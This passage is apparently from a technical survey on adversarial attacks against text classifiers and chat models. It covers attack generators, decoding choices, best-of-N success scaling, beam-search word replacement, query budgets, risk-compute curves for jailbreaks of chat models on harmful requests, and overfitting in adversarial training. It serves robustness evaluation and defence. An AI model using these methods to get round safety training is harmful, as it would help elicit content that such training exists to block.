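Beam search may therefore have done well because it finds attacks that other methods miss, because it led to better stopping decisions, or because it provided a better baseline. To separate these explanations, a researcher could decode from one saved generator with all four methods. The untrained rows already provide such a comparison, since all four methods used the same paraphraser, and beam search came last in both rows.

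The decoding method used for the untrained paraphraser also affects how much training seems to help. On film reviews, the gain is 71 points with beam search before and after training, but 55 points when compared with the untrained paraphraser's best result, 30.6% with sampling. The 55-point gain is a better estimate of what training adds for someone who can choose the decoding method.

### Diversity and fluency

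Several different attacks are more useful to both attackers and defenders than 48 versions of the same sentence. Roth and colleagues print six successful attacks on a news item about falling net sales. All six include the claim that net sales "were limited to EUR 49.8 million", and they differ only in details such as the first word, a capital letter and how much of the second amount they include.

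To measure diversity, the researchers converted the candidates into numerical encodings of their meaning, grouped similar ones automatically, and counted the groups. A candidate that fitted no group counted as a group of its own. They used the two best runs for each decoding method. Low-diversity beam search produced the most varied candidates, and sampling produced the least varied.

High-diversity beam search produced more distinct pairs of neighbouring words than the low-diversity version, but its texts were less varied when sorted by the grouping program. Roth and colleagues suggest that many of the texts were degenerate and the program grouped them together. Garbled text raises the count of distinct word pairs because words in a strange order form pairs that don't occur elsewhere. A developer who used this count to measure diversity might therefore fail to notice that a generator was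 broken.

Median perplexity was about the same for sampling, ordinary beam search and low-diversity beam search, but consistently worse for high-diversity beam search. With one beam per group, the repeated penalties probably pushed later groups towards words that didn't fit.

Comparing decoding methods by perplexity favors beam search, because beam search looks for probable text. Holtzman and colleagues found that the most probable long texts were often bland or repetitive. When GPT-2, an early language model, used beam search to continue a story about unicorns, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. They argue that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human writing, and that a much lower value is a warning sign. Paraphrases are less likely to be repetitive because the original limits what they can say, but researchers have seen similar problems in translation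 with many beams. A developer could therefore compare the candidates' perplexity with that of the original reviews instead of looking for the lowest value.

Roth and colleagues preferred low-diversity beam search overall because it balanced success, diversity and fluency, though they call the choice subjective. On film reviews, its success rate was 28 points below that of ordinary beam search, even at its better temperature. That is a large drop to accept for more variety if the developer needs only one successful attack per review.

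Their preference affects how to read the blind check on financial news, where 59% of the trained generator's attacks kept the true label. Those attacks came from a run with low-diversity beam search, for which success rose about sixfold over the untrained paraphraser. But the researchers compare the 59% with a roughly eightfold rise, which matches the result for ordinary beam search (from 11.3% to 88.1%). The share of ordinary beam-search attacks that keep the true label is unknown.

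### More candidates, more successes

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts, but it can be very misleading when p is the average for all texts. The table applies the formula to the English generator's results with beam search and 48 candidates. The question results are averages over three seeds for the victim based on the language model BERT.

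| Generator and texts | Average successes in 48 | Texts fooled, if all were equally easy | Texts actually fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, film reviews | 19.6 | almost 100% | 85.5% |
| Trained, financial news | 27.6 | almost 100% | 88.1% |
| Untrained, questions | 1.9 | 86% | 42.2% |
| Trained, questions | 26.6 | almost 100% | 95.8% |

On film reviews, an average of 19.6 of the 48 candidates per review succeeded, or 41%. If every review were equally easy to attack and each candidate succeeded or failed independently, almost no reviews would survive all 48, but 14.5% did. The successes must therefore cluster on some reviews, with an average of about 23 on each review that had any.

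Successful attacks can cluster on some questions just because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has an 8% chance of success on half the questions and no chance on the other half. The average success rate is 4%, or about 1.9 successes in 48 attempts, but the model is fooled at least once on only about 49% of questions. Candidates that share most of their words add to the clustering because they tend to succeed or fail together.

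Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how differences in difficulty affect the average success rate. They used data from language models attempting 128 maths problems and from repeated attacks on chat models using 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average usually improved much more slowly, because the easy inputs soon succeeded and only those with tiny success probabilities remained. When there are enough of these very hard inputs, the average success rate after $k$ attempts follows

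$$-\log(\text{success rate}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Once the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of inputs that still resist. With $b = 0.5$, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. With $b = 0.3$, it takes about ten times as many. One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception. Attacks on it eventually succeeded with every request, and its average success rate rose faster than this law predicts.

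Developers can use this regularity to estimate success with more candidates than they can afford to generate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of success probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If the measured success rate with $n$ attempts is $S_n$, their estimate for a larger number $N$ is

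$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ comes from the fitted curve and is small when many inputs are very hard. If 80% of texts are fooled with 48 candidates and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the estimate for 480 candidates is 92%.

A test of this method on attacks against chat models used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate with 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for putting each request's measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That simpler method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Both methods assume that attempts are independent, which fits sampling better than beam search.

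### The number of candidates can change the ranking

In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, a trained generator succeeded more often than random changes to letters and capitals when each had a single attempt. By 15 attempts, the random changes succeeded more often. At 1,000 attempts, they succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained generator on 75%.

The number of candidates per review can also change how checkpoints of the same generator rank. Suppose candidates from checkpoint A succeed half the time on half the reviews and never on the rest, while candidates from checkpoint B succeed 5% of the time on every review. With one candidate per review, A succeeds on 25% of reviews and B on 5%. B overtakes A at 14 candidates, and with 48, B succeeds on 91% of reviews and A on 50%. If the developer plans to use one candidate but validates with 48, the stopping rule will select B even though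 A would perform better in use.

Temperature can have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 answers to each request under each of 49 decoding settings. They varied only how the victim wrote its answers and used no attack generator. A single answer was harmful about 20% of the time under almost every setting, but the chance that at least one of 49 answers was harmful rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success probability for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a little above zero, and that small increase matters a great deal over 49 attempts. An attack generator might likewise score better at a higher temperature even if its typical candidate is no better.

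An attack's budget can affect both its success rate and how robust a defended model looks. *SALSA* (2026), which studies chat models, reports that a trained generator's success rate was 5% with one candidate, 48% with 15, 84% with 50 and 96% with 100. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training seemed to reduce attack success much more when the attack had a small search budget than when it had a large one.

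With sampling, a developer who has already generated 48 candidates can work out the success rate for smaller numbers without generating more. If $c$ of $n$ candidates succeeded on a review, the chance that a random selection of $N$ contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

where $\binom{n}{N}$ is the number of ways to choose $N$ candidates from $n$. With three successes in 48, a selection of ten has a 51% chance of containing one. Averaging this over the validation reviews gives a success rate for ten candidates, and repeating it for other values of $N$ gives the whole curve. For beam search, the developer has to run the search again, because ten beams chosen at random from 48 aren't the ten that a smaller search would have returned.

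More candidates also mean more chances for an invalid attack to pass the automatic checks. Suppose a generator writes no valid attacks, but 2% of its candidates reverse the original opinion, change the victim's label and slip past the contradiction check. The measured success rate is 2% with one candidate per review and 62% with 48 independent candidates. A score that counts a review as a success if any candidate succeeds therefore needs stricter checks than one that averages over candidates.

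### Average candidate, any success, or best text

A developer can score a set of candidates in several ways. The average score shows how good a typical candidate is. Counting any success shows whether the set contains at least one usable attack. Selecting the best text shows how well the generator performs when something else filters its output. These measures can peak at different points in training.

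Suppose half the validation reviews are easy to attack and half are hard, and each attempt is independent. The table follows one training run.

| Checkpoint | Success per candidate, easy reviews | Success per candidate, hard reviews | Average candidate | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 72% |
| Epoch 10 | 50% | 3% | 27% | 81% |
| Epoch 15 | 90% | 0.5% | 45% | 57% |

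The average keeps rising because the generator gets better at attacking the easy reviews. But the share of reviews with at least one successful attack falls after epoch 10, because the generator has almost stopped finding attacks on the hard ones. A developer who used the average to decide when to stop would train past the checkpoint that finds a successful attack on the most reviews.

The multilingual study has this kind of mismatch between its stopping score and its test result. The stopping score is an average over 16 candidates, while the test result counts only the best label-changing text out of 32. Diverse beam search generates both sets. Roth and colleagues selected one text because the rival attacks return only one. But the victim had to classify all 32 candidates before they could select it, so the result still measures success in 32 attempts.

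Their validation average can also end training too early. Suppose all the candidates at one checkpoint change the label and have a text-quality score of 0.5. At the next checkpoint, the victim's confidence falls just as far, but a quarter of the candidates score 0.7 and the rest 0.2. The average quality drops from 0.5 to about 0.33, which counts against the new checkpoint, even though the quality of the text that the test would select rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Roth and colleagues did not report how their checkpoints would have ranked under the test procedure, so it isn't clear whether the mismatch made their runs too long, too short or neither.

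Validating on the best text can also mislead, because the highest of 32 quality scores may belong to a text that the automatic measure overrates. Gao and colleagues' proxy, for example, scored "a tornado" highest as the answer to a riddle about what is full of holes but holds water. A larger candidate set makes such mistakes more likely, so people should read some of the selected texts. In the blind check on financial news, when a method had more than six successful candidates for a news item, the researchers grouped similar ones and took a few from each group. The check's 59% therefore describes a varied selection of successful attacks, and the figure for each item's highest-quality attack could be different.

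The best way to score the candidates depends on how they will be used after training. If a tester will try all 48 against a filter, the relevant measure is the share of reviews for which any candidate succeeds. If every candidate will go into a defended model's training data, the average matters more, since each bad text does some harm. If the generator will supply one text per review, validation should use the same selection rule as the final system.

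Developers who haven't settled on a use can save each candidate with its victim score and its result on every check, then calculate all three measures from the same texts. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated other researchers' experiments partly because the saved data wasn't detailed enough to recalculate the success rates in a comparable way.

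## When should the search for a single adversarial text stop?

An attacker who needs one adversarial example with few changes should usually stop searching at the first success. When developers measure how robust a model is, they should keep searching long after attacks that need little compute have failed, because a short search makes the model look more robust than it is. This section covers attacks that run a new search for each text, usually by replacing words, rather than training a generator.

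### The search loop

Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023), in *BeamAttack*, describe a typical search:

1. Replace each word in turn with a placeholder, and rank the words by how far this lowers the victim's confidence in the true label.
2. For each word, collect up to 50 substitutes from a table of word embeddings and 50 from the language model BERT. Discard those that are a different part of speech or make the text too unlike the original.
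3. Try the substitutes for the most important word, querying the victim on each new text.
4. If the victim errs, stop. Otherwise keep the most promising texts and move on to the next word.

The search ends at the first successful attack or when no words are left to replace. Zhu and colleagues' definition of a valid attack also limits the share of words that can be changed, but their printed algorithm has no step that checks this limit.

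Many attacks also limit the number of queries to the victim model, partly to save time and partly to avoid detection. Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* that some defences check incoming queries for attacks, so an attack that needs many queries is easier to block.

The first successful text isn't always the best one available. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) therefore continued searching until they had several successful texts, usually ten, and kept the one closest in meaning to the original. Waiting for 20 instead of ten changed the average BODEGA score by at most 0.003 in three small tests. They did not report a comparison with stopping at the first success, so the benefit of waiting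 for ten is unknown.

### Beam search over word replacements

Greedy search, the simplest kind, keeps only the best text at each step, while beam search keeps several. Suppose a victim model is 95% confident that "the plot is slow and dull" is negative, and a beam search keeps two texts at each step.

| Step | New texts and the victim's confidence in "negative" | Texts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "dull" | "quiet" 0.70, "dry" 0.74, "flat" 0.80 | "slow and quiet", "slow and dry" |
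| Replace "slow" | "gradual and quiet" 0.60, "unhurried and quiet" 0.55, "gradual and dry" 0.62, "unhurried and dry" 0.41 | success with "unhurried and dry" |

A greedy search would have kept only "slow and quiet" after the first step and missed the success.

Each beam in this search is a complete text ranked by the victim's response, whereas beam search in decoding ranks unfinished texts by the generator's own probabilities. Ranking each text takes one query to the victim. The ranking ignores fluency, so text quality depends on the filters applied to the substitutes.

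Beam search can still go wrong if all the texts kept at the first step are poor, because every later text inherits their changes. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by considering earlier texts alongside the new ones when choosing which to keep, and BeamAttack does much the same. The search can then leave a word unchanged if replacing it doesn't help. For long texts, which are easier to attack, Zhao and colleagues run ordinary beam search first and use the improved version only if that fails.

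### What a wider search gains

Zhu and colleagues tested several beam sizes on film reviews, with a BERT classifier as the victim.

| Texts kept per step | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity to original | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 89.0% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 101 |
| 2 | 90.6% | 15.3% | 82.0% | 150 |
| 5 | 91.6% | 15.1% | 82.8% | 313 |
| 7 | 92.3% | 15.1% | 83.0% | 411 |
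| 10 | 92.6% | 15.1% | 83.1% | 516 |

The second beam takes about 49 extra queries and adds 1.6 points. Going from seven beams to ten takes 105 extra queries and adds 0.3 points, which could be chance in a test on 1,000 reviews.

Better substitutes helped more than extra beams. In a separate test, substitutes from word embeddings alone gave 89.0% success with 101 queries, and adding BERT's suggestions raised success to 95.3% and queries to 140. The first result almost exactly matches the greedy row above, so the beam-size test probably used embeddings alone. The full attack, with ten beams and both sources, reached 97.9% success.

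Fazla and colleagues extended BeamAttack to also delete words, and tested it on five misinformation tasks. The attack changed the label on at least 97% of texts in four tasks, and on 80% to 100% of rumour threads, depending on the victim model. They conclude that robust victims require stronger attack settings, which raise the success rate but lower text quality, and their results on propaganda seem to fit this.

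| Victim | Texts kept per step | Substitutes per word | Success rate | Semantic score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, an older type of network | 25 | 50 | 97% | 0.80 | 593 |
| BERT | 60 | 80 | 98% | 0.77 | 1,373 |
| RoBERTa, trained on attacks | 60 | 80 | 97% | 0.55 | 10,287 |

The fall from 0.77 to 0.55 probably happened because small changes rarely fool the RoBERTa classifier, so the search has to make larger ones. Stronger settings can't explain the fall, because the attacks on BERT and RoBERTa used the same settings.

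Another test supports this. On 30 propaganda texts, again with RoBERTa as the victim, Fazla and colleagues raised both the beam size and the number of substitutes from 10 to 100. Success rose from 93% to 100%, a difference of only two texts, and the semantic score rose from 0.58 to 0.63. A wider search has a better chance of finding a success that needs few changes. But the wider search used about 16,500 queries per text instead of 531.

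In the 2024 shared task described earlier, however, human annotators found that only 7% of this team's texts had kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of these texts were attacks on the RoBERTa fact-checking classifier, for which the attack's average semantic score was 0.84. One attack changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

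Fazla and colleagues blame the deletions and the language model's suggestions, which are chosen to fit the sentence regardless of the meaning of the word they replace. They also suspect that the large beam size contributed. This is plausible, since trying more substitutes gives the search more chances to find an absurd word that fools the victim model. But they did not ask people to compare texts from narrow and wide searches, so it is still unclear whether the wider search made the text worse.

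### How success grows with the number of queries

Roth and colleagues compared their English generator with nine search-based attacks under the same constraints. The table shows six of these on film reviews.

| Attack | Search method | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces words, using a language model | 2 beams, 5 substitutes per word | 42 | 39.6% |
| Replaces words, using embeddings (TextFooler) | greedy, 50 substitutes | 52 | 67.7% |
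| Replaces words, using a language model | 5 beams, 25 substitutes | 282 | 69.4% |
| Replaces words, using embeddings | genetic algorithm, 50 substitutes | 512 | 86.9% |
| Replaces words, using a language model | 10 beams, 50 substitutes | 790 | 77.2% |
| Replaces, adds and deletes words, using a language model | 5 beams, 25 substitutes | 976 | 93.9% |
| Trained generator | 48 candidates from beam search | 48 | 85.5% |

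Success generally rises with the number of queries, but this trend is across different attacks rather than within one attack given more time. The three attacks that replace words using a language model and beam search come closest to a single attack with a growing budget, and their success rises from 39.6% to 69.4% and then to 77.2%. Letting the attack add and delete words raised success to 93.9%, with the same beam size and number of substitutes as the 69.4% attack.

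The generator uses 48 queries per review, 928 fewer than the strongest search, but that count excludes training. If a run lasted the full 100 epochs and the victim scored every candidate, training would take about 16 million queries, and the generator would have to attack about 17,600 reviews to make up for them. That could be worthwhile for someone who attacks texts in bulk, but not for someone who wants to test a classifier on a few hundred.

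In the multilingual study, Roth and colleagues gave two search-based attacks limits ranging from 16 to 4,096 queries per text and compared them with their own generator at 32 queries. The generator did much better than both searches at low limits. In many cases at least one search overtook it, but only after 512 or more queries. The search that only replaced words was the better of the two at low limits, and the one that could also insert and merge words was better at high limits. The latter took about ten times as long per query, so equal query limits didn't mean equal work.

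Other comparisons also depend on the query limit. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) found that the best search method varied with the query limit and the victim model. Ranking the words first uses queries, and on short language-inference texts the ranking sometimes didn't help enough to justify them. *BufferSearch* (2023) reports that its own attack did several times better than TextFooler and PWWS when the limit was low.

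### When the attack tests a defended model

A limit on queries lowers the measured attack success rate if it ends searches that would have succeeded later. The developer may then mistake a model that takes more queries to attack for one that resists attacks.

Zhu and colleagues' results show how this could happen. They retrained a film-review classifier with 1,000 adversarial examples added to its training data. BeamAttack's success rate barely changed, from 99.87% to 99.75%, but the average number of queries rose about 8%, from 563 to 606, and the share of words it had to change rose from 8.2% to 8.7%. With a limit of a few hundred queries, the same comparison could have shown a larger fall in the success rate.

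A larger search budget doesn't help if the attack is unsuited to the defence. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and others on 12 defences for language models. Almost no attacks succeeded in the original tests, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Stopping early on purpose

Stopping a search once it succeeds doesn't lower the success rate and may provide better training data. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposes stopping early in this way, under the name "friendly adversarial training".

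Zhang and colleagues argue that always training on the highest-loss input is too pessimistic and can make the model worse on ordinary inputs. In their view, training only needs examples that the current model gets confidently wrong. Among those, they choose the one with the lowest loss:

$$x'_{\text{friendly}}=\arg\min_{x'\in A(x)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\quad\text{where } f_\theta \text{ confidently misclassifies } x'$$

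Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives the true one probabilities of 0.90, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.04 on four allowed versions of an input. The developer counts an error as confident if the wrong label gets at least 0.6. Standard training uses the last version, with a loss of 3.22. Friendly training uses the third, with a loss of 1.05. It can't use the first two because the model still classifies them correctly.

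In practice, Zhang and colleagues approximate a solution to this problem by changing the input in small steps that raise the loss and stopping early. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses the method as one of its defences and describes two settings. One caps the number of steps, and the other ends the search sooner if the model already misclassifies the input. Zhang and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on adversarial risk, and report that their models became robust without getting worse on ordinary inputs.

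The argument may be even stronger for text. An image attack keeps every change within a fixed distance of the original, which normally preserves the true label. A text attack that continues after its first success may replace more words, and each replacement could change the text's meaning. The highest-loss version of a negative review might be a positive review with the wrong label. Word-replacement attacks that stop at the first success avoid some of this risk, though they may stop at an example that the model gets only slightly wrong.

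### Measuring risk against compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose replacing the success rate at one fixed step with a curve showing how that rate grows with compute. They tested this on chat models, where an attack succeeds if the model complies with a harmful request. If one model complies at the first attempt and another at the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts gives both the same result.

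For $N$ attacked requests and a limit of $\lambda$ steps, they define risk and average compute as

$$R(\lambda)=\frac{\text{requests with a success by step }\lambda}{N},\qquad C(\lambda)=\frac{K_1+K_2+\dots+K_N}{N}$$

where $K_i$ is the total cost of the steps spent on request $i$. Those steps end at the first success or at step $\lambda$, whichever comes first. They measure cost in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations, and include the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the model that judges the answers. Plotting $R$ against $C$ for each limit gives the risk-compute curve.

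Suppose each step uses 5 TFLOPs. Attacks on three of four requests succeed, at steps 1, 2 and 4, and the attack on the fourth never does. With a limit of two steps, the risk is 50% and the average compute is (5 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 8.75 TFLOPs. This average is the "compute to 50% risk", one of two summary measures. The other, average efficiency, is the area under the curve of risk against average compute, divided by the highest average compute.

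The paper compared three kinds of attack: ready-made prompt templates, prompts that another language model rewrites after each refusal, and a gradient-based search for disruptive strings of tokens. The table gives results for two of these after each training stage of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training stage | Templates: success in 10 steps | Templates: compute to 50% risk | Gradient search: success in 10 steps | Gradient search: compute to 50% risk |
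|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 9.2 | 100% | 59.3 |
| Trained on example answers | 50% | 52.4 | 31% | not reached |
| Trained on preferences | 67% | 40.9 | 52% | 521.2 |
| Trained with checkable rewards | 90% | 25.7 | 54% | 503.6 |

After preference training, the success rates of the two attacks differ by 15 points, but the gradient search needs about 13 times as much compute to reach 50% risk. More compute can also change which model resists better. When the attacker rewrote prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model resisted better than a version with extra safety training at low compute, but worse at high compute. Stopping the test early would have led a defender who expects persistent attackers to choose the wrong model.

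Measuring compute can also exaggerate the robustness of larger models, because each query to them takes more compute. The gradient search needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. The larger model needs about 14 times as much compute per token, so most of the difference may come from its size. The search did also succeed less often on the larger model, with a success rate of 73% after ten steps, compared with 99% on the smaller one.

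The absolute figures also need checking, because by the paper's own formula one call to the 8-billion-parameter judge with about 2,000 tokens of input takes 32 TFLOPs, more than several of the reported totals. The tests stopped at ten steps and included no attacks adapted to a particular defence, so a more determined attacker would probably do better.

A developer can draw a similar curve for a text classifier from a single set of searches, as long as the limit doesn't affect how the search proceeds. The developer sets a high limit and records how many queries each text took to succeed. If four of five texts succeed after 30, 80, 200 and 900 queries and the fifth never does, the success rate is 40% at a limit of 100 queries, 60% at 500 and 80% at 1,000.

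## Does a classifier trained on attacks overfit to them?

A classifier can become worse at resisting attacks, including the kind it trains on, if training goes on long enough. Researchers established this for image classifiers in 2020. For text classifiers, the clearest evidence comes from one small experiment with very long training runs. In larger experiments with short runs, resistance kept improving.

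### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

Rice and colleagues trained image classifiers on fresh attacks, using a ten-step search to approximate the maximum in the min-max formula. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update). It had risen to 51.4% by the end of training, although the error on attacked training images kept falling. The same happened on other datasets.

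| Dataset | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly optimistic, because Rice and colleagues found them using the test set. When they instead held out 1,000 training images and chose a checkpoint by its error on attacked versions of those images, the test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the same network's best checkpoint. Ordinary early stopping therefore works well here, as long as the validation images are attacked too.

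Early stopping also accounted for most of the apparent progress of newer training methods. TRADES, then one of the best, had a published error of 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. When they stopped the older, simpler method early, it reached an error of 42.3% with the same network and attack.

Other remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping when used alone. Penalizing large weights left a final error of 53.0% or more, and two ways of altering the training images left about 49%. Larger networks had lower errors but still got worse late in training. Only extra images, labelled by another classifier, clearly improved on early stopping, with an error of 40.2%, and that result also required choosing the right checkpoint.

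The learning-rate schedule affects whether a patience rule finds the best checkpoint. The best checkpoint came just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, so a rule that ended the run on a plateau before the cut would have missed it. Smoother schedules removed the sudden improvement, but the classifiers still overfitted and their best checkpoints were worse.

### Memorised labels

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that robust overfitting happens because the classifier memorises labels that are too certain. A training label normally gives one class a probability of 100% and the others zero, but some examples are ambiguous, and an attack makes them more ambiguous.

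They worked with images, but the same problem arises with text. Suppose 60% of readers would call a lukewarm review positive, and its label is "positive". The loss is 0.51 if the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.6, and 0.05 if it gives 0.95. Training therefore keeps pushing the classifier towards more confidence than the text justifies. No general pattern in the language supports that confidence, so the classifier has to memorise the review.

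Dong and colleagues tested whether networks can memorise attacked images by replacing the true labels with random ones. The standard method failed to learn the random labels, but TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, so the network had enough capacity to memorise them. They then added a penalty for overconfident predictions, which removed most of the robust overfitting. This supports their explanation, though the penalty could also help for other reasons.

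### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is much more sudden and occurs in training with one-step attacks, which make a single large change along the gradient instead of several small ones. Within about an epoch, the classifier can lose almost all its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on. Rice and colleagues treat this as separate from robust overfitting, which can also affect one-step training.

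Validating with the one-step attack won't reveal the collapse. A developer who validates with a multi-step attack can detect it and go back to the last checkpoint before it happened. In text, the nearest equivalent to one-step training makes a single change to the word embeddings, but attacks that search through word replacements have no such step.

### Is text different?

Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model and need only a few epochs of training, so they have less time to overfit. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for one ordinary epoch and three adversarial ones. On long film reviews, their attack's success rate against BERT fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 94.0% to 94.5%.

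Text also has features that could make overfitting worse. Attacks are slow to generate, so Yoo and Qi made new ones once per epoch instead of at every training step. Word replacements that change the true label also give the classifier wrong answers to memorise. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) suggest that such examples encourage overfitting. They found that three kinds of training on word replacements lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 93.5% to about 92.6%. This drop is consistent with memorisation, but they did not test that explanation by varying the length of training.

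Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, did compare different lengths. Prefix-tuning leaves a language model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra vectors that the model processes before the text. They used GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters, and 6,920 training sentences from SST-2, a film-review dataset.

Their first experiment trained on small changes to word embeddings, which need not correspond to any real text. One version capped the size of the change to each word, and the other capped the total change to the sentence. The table gives the percentage of 1,821 test sentences that each model classified correctly.

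| Test | Per-word limit, 20 epochs | Per-word limit, 100 epochs | Sentence limit, 20 epochs | Sentence limit, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.9 | 93.6 | 89.5 | 93.7 |
| Synonyms (PWWS) | 34.7 | 30.6 | 32.0 | 30.5 |
| Look-alike characters (VIPER) | 22.4 | 7.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Paraphrases (SCPN) | 39.4 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 33.1 |
| Word and character changes (TextBugger) | 29.0 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
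| Fixed trigger words (UAT) | 7.0 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 9.0 |

Stopping at 20 epochs gave better resistance to synonyms, look-alike characters and paraphrases in both versions, but cost three to four points of ordinary accuracy. The exception that Yang and Liu point out is the trigger attack, which puts the same few words in front of every input. With the sentence limit, early stopping lowered accuracy under this attack from 9.0% to 8.6%, a difference of about seven sentences, which could easily be chance. With the per-word limit, early stopping raised it. (Another table in the paper swaps the labels of the two 100-epoch models, but under either labelling one version improves and the other gets worse.)

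These results don't quite show robust overfitting. None of the five test attacks was the one used in training, so the model may have kept its resistance to embedding changes throughout. Long training may also reduce resistance even when it includes no attacks. After 100 epochs, an ordinarily trained model classified only 16.6% of sentences correctly under the synonym attack and 1.9% under the look-alike attack, but the comparison doesn't include one stopped at 20 epochs.

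### Which validation measure should the developer watch?

Yang and Liu's second experiment is closer to the image studies, because they trained on real attacked sentences and tested with the same attack. The table shows the percent accuracy of the model trained on look-alike characters.

| Validation measure | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.6 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 100 |
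| Look-alike characters (training attack) | 53.3 | 63.6 | 52.2 | 50 |
| Synonyms | 38.9 | 36.0 | 25.5 | 20 |
| Paraphrases | 50.9 | 45.5 | 36.2 | 20 |
| Word and character changes | 37.5 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 20 |
| Fixed trigger words | 10.5 | 21.0 | 5.2 | 50 |

Accuracy under the training attack fell by 11 points between epochs 50 and 100. With 1,821 test sentences, the standard error of each figure is about 1.2 points, so the choice of sentences can't explain the fall. This looks like robust overfitting, although Yang and Liu do not report whether resistance on the training sentences was still rising.

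Whether accuracy peaked and then fell depended on the attack. When the model trained on paraphrases, its accuracy under that attack rose from 54.6% to 62.9%, then fell to 59.9%. When it trained on synonyms, its accuracy under the synonym attack was still rising at epoch 100, going from 48.1% to 55.1% and then 56.6%. Over the same period, its accuracy on look-alike characters fell from 42.1% to 23.0%. A developer who tracked only accuracy under the synonym attack would have kept the last checkpoint and lost almost half of the model's accuracy on look-alike characters.

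**Clean accuracy**, the share of unattacked texts that the model classifies correctly, is the least reliable of these measures for choosing a robust model. Choosing by clean accuracy led to epoch 100 in all three runs, and in the look-alike run that checkpoint was the worst of the three under every attack. Altinisik and colleagues found the same conflict between clean accuracy and robustness when they compared training methods. On long film reviews, a method that trains on changed embeddings had the best clean accuracy, 93.8%, but TextFooler, a synonym-replacing attack, succeeded against it 94.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ordinary BERT.

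Measuring accuracy only under the training attack can also miss a loss of resistance to other attacks. Yoo and Qi trained one version of BERT on an attack that replaces words with a language model's suggestions. On Yelp business reviews, that attack's success rate fell from 47.1% to 27.9%, but the success rate of TextFooler, which wasn't used in training, rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. This was unusual, since adversarial training lowered the success rate of unseen attacks in 59 of their 64 comparisons. But the training attacks and the unseen attacks all replaced words, so the comparisons don't show how well resistance carries over to paraphrases or misspellings.

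**Accuracy under an unseen attack** gives better warning that the classifier is specialising, but one such attack isn't enough. In the look-alike run, accuracy is highest at epoch 20 under paraphrases and at epoch 50 under trigger words. A developer could require a minimum clean accuracy and then compare the remaining checkpoints under several attacks. With a minimum of 88%, only epochs 50 and 100 would qualify, and epoch 50 is more accurate than epoch 100 under all five attacks. The final test should use an attack that played no part in choosing the checkpoint, just as it uses texts kept out of validation.

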